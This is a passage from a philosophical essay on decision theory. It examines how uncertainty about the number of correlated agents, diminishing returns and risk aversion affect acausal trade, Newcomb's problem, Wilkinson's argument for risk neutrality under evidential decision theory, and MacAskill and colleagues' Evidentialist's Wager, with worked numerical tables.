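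The model allows returns to diminish within each place, which makes trade worthwhile. In an example that Treutlein adapts from Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total number of units the two spend on her goal. Bob's is √(2a) + √(2b), where a and b are the amounts that Alice and Bob spend on his. If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.16. If each instead spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, she gets about 11.3 and he about 3.85.

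If returns in the example instead diminish only in the total across the two places, Bob's utility is √(2(a + b)), and he no longer cares where the units are spent. Alice gains only if they spend more than 10 units in total on her goal, which leaves fewer than 5 for Bob, so no trade can benefit both.

How quickly returns diminish within each place also affects how much of the gain from trade remains under uncertainty. Treutlein studies two equally common types and uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The table uses his formulas to show the gain from trade, as a percentage of what an agent gets without trade, for different probabilities that another agent is of the other type.

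| Probability of the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units of resources | Logarithmic returns, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |
| 1/100 | 0.005% | 0 | 0.7% |

With square-root returns, the gain from trade is roughly proportional to the square of the probability that the other type exists, as in Armstrong's model. With logarithmic returns and a billion units, the gain is almost proportional to the probability itself, because the first few units spent on the other type's goal do so much good that agents keep spending them even when they doubt that type exists. With only a hundred units, trade stops when the probability falls to 1%.

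Faster diminishing returns within each place therefore make trade larger and more robust, whereas faster diminishing returns in the world's total have the opposite effect on the gamble over N. Treutlein warns that his results depend on all agents sharing the same prior beliefs about types, and that relaxing this assumption could reduce the gains further or break the analysis.

Whether cooperation is worthwhile can also depend on the number of agents. In another of his examples, each agent either adds 2 to the goals of both types or adds 3 to its own type's goal alone, and any other agent is equally likely to be of either type. If everyone makes the same choice and there is one other agent, cooperating gives an expected utility of 2 + 2 = 4, while refusing gives 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5. With ten others, cooperating gives 22 and refusing gives 18. The two choices are equally good with two others. Because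 the contributions add up, a 1% chance of a thousand others is as good a reason to cooperate as ten others for certain.

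## Does the difference vanish when many agents choose alike?

An agent that treats its own choice as a guide to what similar agents will choose is in effect choosing for all of them, and their good and bad luck may average out. One person with a square-root objective does worse by trading a certain workshop for a 1% chance of a hundred. But if ten thousand people each make that trade, they will probably end up with close to ten thousand workshops in total, about as many as if each had built one for certain. The two options might then be equally good, even for someone whose returns diminish.

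### Newcomb's problem

Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about whether an agent should count what similar agents do. According to PhilPapers' *causal decision theory*, philosophers developed the causal theory in response to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick set out in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take it alone, or left it empty if she expected you to take both.

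Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome given the act, so taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theory counts only causal dependence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. Your choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, so on this theory taking both is always worth $1,000 more.

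Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or both. In a 2009 survey cited in *can you control the past*, 31% favoured taking both and 21% favoured taking one. Another 47% gave neither answer, about half of them because they didn't know the problem well enough.

The choice of a similar agent in a distant galaxy is like the contents of the opaque box. We can't affect it, but our own choice may be evidence of what it is.

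### An argument that evidentialists must be neutral about risk

Wilkinson uses the choice described earlier between saving one person for certain and saving 38 people if a roulette wheel lands on zero, which has a 1-in-37 chance. The gamble saves slightly more people on average, 38/37 or about 1.03, but with a square-root utility it is worth only (√38)/37, or about 0.17, compared with 1 for the certain rescue.

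His argument that an evidentialist should choose the wheel has four premises:

1. The universe contains a vast number of agents who face moral choices with similar stakes and odds.
2. Their choices are correlated with ours, so what we choose is evidence of what they choose.
3. Moral value adds up across places, and distant people count as much as nearby ones.
4. The results of the agents' gambles are independent, so one wheel landing on zero tells us nothing about the others.

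Under EDT, we then compare n certain rescues with n spins of the wheel. By the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent spins is almost certainly close to the expected result. If n is large enough, the spins will almost certainly save more people in total, so even a cautious person should prefer them.

Critics may deny the second premise by saying that we learn about similar agents from our own desires or impulses, and that the choice itself adds no further evidence. Wilkinson replies that similar agents also respond to their impulses in similar ways, and that we find out how we respond only by choosing. The third premise limits the argument to moral choices. A gambler who cares only about her own winnings gains nothing when a stranger wins, so she can be as cautious as before.

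Wilkinson's draft gives the number of repetitions in his square-root example as 1,000 in words but 10 in symbols. Recalculating the example shows that only 1,000 works.

| Agents choosing alike | Value of the certain rescues | Value of the spins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.55 |
| 358 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 31.62 | 31.90 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 101.3 |

With ten agents, the certain rescues are still worth twice as much. The spins overtake them at about 358 agents. (Someone with linear value and the risk weighting r(p) = p² needs about 16,500.)

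### Objectives that never switch

Adding more agents doesn't always make the difference vanish. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, examines the same mathematics for one person who makes many decisions, and finds several exceptions. He compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101. With a square-root utility, the gamble must be repeated more than 2,540 times to be better than the certain cure, and with a logarithmic one, about 5,060 times. For any finite number of repetitions, some utility function is curved enough to still favour the certain cure.

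His theorem also requires that the utility function u always increase with value, and that its absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, either always rise or always fall as value increases. Absolute risk aversion measures how strongly the curve bends relative to its slope. For the square root, it is 1/(2v) at value v, which falls as v increases. For 1 − exp(−v), it is always 1, and the certain rescue remains better however many agents there are.

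The condition isn't quite sufficient, though. An example is u(v) = −e^(−v) − e^(−2v), whose absolute risk aversion falls steadily from 5/3 to 1. If n agents all choose the certain rescue, the outcome is worth −e^(−n) − e^(−2n). If they all spin, nobody is rescued with probability (36/37)^n, and that outcome is worth −2. This possibility alone makes spinning worse for every n. Each extra agent who spins reduces the chance that nobody is rescued by only 1/37 of its value, while each extra agent who chooses the certain rescue closes at least 63% of the remaining gap between the utility and its upper limit of 0.

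A ceiling doesn't always have this effect. If n rescues are worth n/(n + 1), the spins become better than the certain rescues at about 1,400 agents, because this curve approaches its ceiling more slowly.

Armstrong's comparison is one of the exceptions, because a 1/Ω chance of Ω agents has the same expected number of agents as one certain agent. With any strictly concave utility, the certain option stays better for every finite number of repetitions, though the difference in value can become negligible. The original version of the roulette example, in which the wheel saves 37 people instead of 38, has the same problem.

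### Infinitely many agents

Wilkinson accepts that these exceptions defeat the argument when the number of agents is finite. He thinks the argument succeeds if there are infinitely many agents, as several leading cosmological theories imply.

Both options then save infinitely many people, so he needs a way to rank infinite worlds. He uses a principle he calls Expansionism. We add up the differences in value between two worlds within some distance of a point in space and time, and let the distance grow. The first world is better if it eventually moves ahead and stays ahead, whichever point we chose. With infinitely many independent spins, the world where everyone spins is certain to be better by this test, so a cautious person has no reason to reject it.

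In Armstrong's comparison, the two options don't become equal even with infinitely many agents. When they have the same expected value, the running difference between them keeps crossing zero as the region grows. Wilkinson concludes that neither world is better and that, with minor exceptions, the two are incomparable rather than equally good.

The infinite argument also works better against caution than against diminishing returns. Wilkinson assumes that every rescue has the same moral value and that the agent's caution comes from her attitude to risk. But for someone who wants at least one colony of snow leopards to exist, colonies after the first add no value. If infinitely many agents create colonies, she gets all she wants whether they choose the safe method or the risky one, so only the possibility that there are few agents gives her a reason to choose between the methods. If there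 are few agents, she should still prefer the safe one.

Wilkinson suggests that his conclusion would extend to views such as averageism, since a large enough background makes them nearly additive. On EDT, however, we must consider the behaviour of everyone who chooses as we do, so the background has to be large compared with all of them together.

### Independent gambles and shared facts

The law of large numbers also requires the gambles to be sufficiently independent. Suppose 10,000 agents in separate galaxies can each either build one workshop for certain or try a method with a 1% chance of producing a hundred workshops. If success depends on local weather, some attempts will succeed and most will fail. If it depends on an unknown law of physics, either every attempt succeeds or none does.

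Under the square-root objective, the certain workshops are worth √10,000 = 100, and the independent attempts are worth about 99.9. But if a single law of physics determines whether every attempt succeeds, there is a 1% chance of a million workshops and a 99% chance of none. The expected value is then 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, a tenth of the value of the certain workshops, which is the same ratio that one agent acting alone faces.

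The table divides the value of the gambles by the value of the certain workshops.

| Value of N workshops | One agent | 10,000 agents, independent gambles | 10,000 agents, one shared fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (linear) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| √N | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| log(1 + N) | 0.067 | 0.999 | 0.015 |
| 1 − exp(−N/1000) | 0.95 | nearly 1 | 0.01 |

Under the last two objectives, the gamble looks worse when many agents choose alike and its outcome depends on a fact they share than it does to a single agent. Under the fourth, one agent loses only 5% by gambling. But when 10,000 agents choose alike, the certain option brings them close to the ceiling, while the gamble has only a 1% chance of doing so. An evidentialist with this objective therefore has much more reason to be cautious about shared uncertainty than someone who considers only her own workshop.

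Many real gambles combine local luck with doubt about a theory that applies everywhere. Suppose a theory is as likely to be true as false, and the method has a 2% chance of success in each galaxy if the theory is true and no chance if it is false. Each agent still has a 1% chance overall. Only the local luck averages out across galaxies, so the ratio is about 0.71 under the square-root objective.

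Wilkinson also considers dependent gambles. For example, if a risky strategy saves lives here, that may be evidence that it works elsewhere. He uses a version of the law of large numbers that allows some dependence, provided that the variance of each gamble is bounded and the correlation between two gambles approaches zero as they get further apart. He finds the second condition highly plausible because the results of our choices should be weaker evidence about results further away.

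That is reasonable for weather, but less so for whether a theory is true. If a vaccine works on human bodies, it works on identical bodies a billion light years away. When a shared fact decides every gamble, adding infinitely many agents doesn't help either. In the workshop example, Expansionism would give a 1% chance that the gambles lead to a better world and a 99% chance of a worse one. Neither option is guaranteed to be better, so a cautious person can still refuse the gamble.

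The number of agents, N, is a shared fact of this kind because it is the same for everyone in a world. Some of the uncertainty about N can average out, as it does when a hundred rooms fill independently. But in the estimates by Sandberg and colleagues, the greatest uncertainty is about how easily life begins, which may be much the same for every suitable planet. Agents who all choose alike can't spread that risk among themselves. Anthropic decision theory gave the same result. Workshop owners who all followed one policy under the square-root objective still acted as if the populous world had a probability of 9% instead of 50%.

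### When the number of correlated agents is unknown

Wilkinson also discusses uncertainty about numbers, but in his case the agents spin independent wheels and we are unsure how many wheels there are. He supposes that there may be infinitely many correlated agents or only finitely many. Choosing the option with the higher expected value makes the world infinitely better if there are infinitely many, and can make it worse by only a finite amount if there are finitely many. He concludes that even a probability of 0.001 for the infinite case is enough for neutrality, unless our attitude to risk is extreme enough to give bizarre verdicts in other cases.

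This can be a good reason to take independent gambles while N is unknown. It doesn't make us neutral about N itself, because the gamble in Armstrong's comparison is on the number of agents.

Infinity isn't always necessary. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a woman is alone and a 1% chance that n agents choose alike, and she has to decide between the certain rescue and the wheel. Under the square-root utility, spinning loses 0.83 if she is alone and gains about 0.0134 × √n if the others exist. She should spin once n is above about 38 million. (These must be an outsider's probabilities, or she counts the other agents twice.)

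With some ceilings on value, no number of agents is large enough to make spinning better. If n rescues are worth n/(n + 1), spinning loses about 0.47 when she is alone and gains less than 0.000005 when others exist, whatever n is. So a one-in-10,000 chance of being alone makes the certain rescue better. Wilkinson would count this among the extreme attitudes to risk, but it is less strange if the ceiling is part of her goal.

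He leaves it to readers whether to accept neutrality or to treat it as an objection to EDT. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) raises another objection to applying EDT to similar agents. It describes a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. The original case involves memory loss, but the paper argues that the same bets work against two similar agents who share an account, want it to grow and can't communicate. An evidentialist might respond by restricting EDT to cases in which her choice isn't evidence about similar decisions, but that would also remove the correlations that Wilkinson's argument depends on.

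### The Evidentialist's Wager

Someone who doubts EDT may still have reason to follow it. MacAskill and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes contain doses of a cure for a fatal disease. Box A certainly contains one dose. Box B contains ten if the predictor expected you to take only box B, and none otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, EDT values taking box B alone at 9.9 lives and taking both boxes at 1.1, a difference of 8.8 lives. On causal decision theory, taking both saves one more life than taking box B alone.

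MacAskill and colleagues argue that someone unsure which decision theory is right should hedge, giving more weight to the theory on which more is at stake. They support this with two cases. In the first, taking only the opaque box is evidence that a million lives will be saved, and the only reason to take both is a stick of gum. Most people would probably give up the gum, even if they favour causal decision theory. In the second, taking both boxes causes a million more lives to be saved, and the only reason evidential decision theory recommends taking one is the gum. Taking both seems right here.

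Suppose you give EDT a probability of only 1%. Weighted by probability, its 8.8 lives in favor of taking one box count for 0.088, against 0.99 in favor of taking both under causal decision theory, so you should take both. But if others face the same problem, your choice is also evidence about how many lives they save. The stakes on EDT need to be 11.25 times as large for you to take one box. If taking one box raises the probability that each of the others does so by one percentage point, 1,025 others are enough. MacAskill and colleagues consider 1,025 conservative, because Bostrom has estimated that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives.

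The argument depends on hedging, which the paper treats as an open question. If we are unsure how to choose between decision theories, we may also be unsure how to choose between ways of hedging, and so on without end.

The stated requirement is an expected number of correlated agents, so a small chance of very many should be enough, and under a total objective it is. Suppose the predictor is perfect, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that 10,000 agents exist and choose exactly alike, and otherwise only one agent exists. Under EDT, the possibility of 10,000 agents multiplies the stakes by 0.999 + 0.001 × 10,000, or about 11.

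If value is the square root of the number of lives saved, the crowd multiplies the stakes by only 0.999 + 0.001 × √10,000, or about 1.1. Raising the stakes elevenfold would take a crowd of about 100 million agents. The size of the crowd is the same for every agent, so diminishing returns greatly weaken the Wager in the same way as Armstrong's gamble.

If 10,000 agents certainly exist, the stakes on EDT under the square-root objective are a hundred times as large as for one agent. The stakes on causal decision theory also change, contrary to the claim that correlated agents leave them unaffected. One more dose matters less when thousands of other agents are already saving lives, so these stakes fall by a factor of roughly 100 to 200. The ratio between the theories' stakes therefore grows about as much as on a total objective, where only the stakes on EDT change. Additive value is needed only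 for the step from a crowd that certainly exists to a small chance of a much larger one.

MacAskill and colleagues conclude that, in an infinite universe, anyone who gives EDT a probability above zero should follow it, on at least one leading way of comparing infinite worlds. They acknowledge that this method conflicts with the principle that a world is better if some people are better off and nobody is worse off. The conclusion is also a form of fanaticism, because someone who thinks EDT is almost certainly false must still follow it.

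### Agents who want the opposite

Correlated agents can also work against you. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, box A contains $10,000 for a good charity and box B contains $20,000 or nothing. You have an evil twin who always chooses as you do but gives the money to a charity that undoes the work of yours, dollar for dollar. The twin's boxes hold half as much as yours. Under causal decision theory, taking both boxes is worth $10,000 more, with or without the twin. Under EDT, taking one box would be worth $9,600 more without the twin, but the twin cancels half of this, leaving $4,800.

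If the universe contained as many evil twins as good ones, with equal stakes, their effects would cancel out and only your own decision would matter. Agents who choose the opposite of what you do raise a similar problem. Wilkinson replies that his argument holds as long as such agents are a minority, because the law of large numbers then still favours the option with the higher expected value.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that an exact balance between agents who choose as we do and agents who choose the opposite would be a striking coincidence. If more agents chose the opposite, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, but the stakes would still be high. The same reply could apply to good and evil twins.

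This reply is weaker than it looks, because we have to choose without knowing which group is larger. Suppose there are either 600 good twins and 400 evil ones or the reverse, with equal probability. One group outnumbers the other by 200 in each case, but the expected difference between the number of good and evil twins is zero. Under EDT, we then have no reason to expect more good than harm from the twins, so their existence doesn't raise the stakes of either choice.

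A better reply is that we have some evidence about which agents are more common. Wilkinson and MacAskill et al. both argue by induction from our own case. Each of us knows that at least one agent reasons and chooses as we do, and it would be surprising if we were unusual. Our values may be common for similar reasons. For example, evolution might tend to produce agents who prefer happiness to suffering, though it gives much less reason to expect them to share our taste in paint.

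On a total objective, even a slight imbalance in goals is enough for the Wager when the number of agents is large. If 10¹⁶ agents choose as we do and face similar stakes, and we expect 50.0001% of them to share our goals, then we expect those who do to outnumber those who don't by 20 billion. The Wager then depends on a deviation of one part in a million from an even split, which is far smaller than anyone could detect from the evidence about distant agents.
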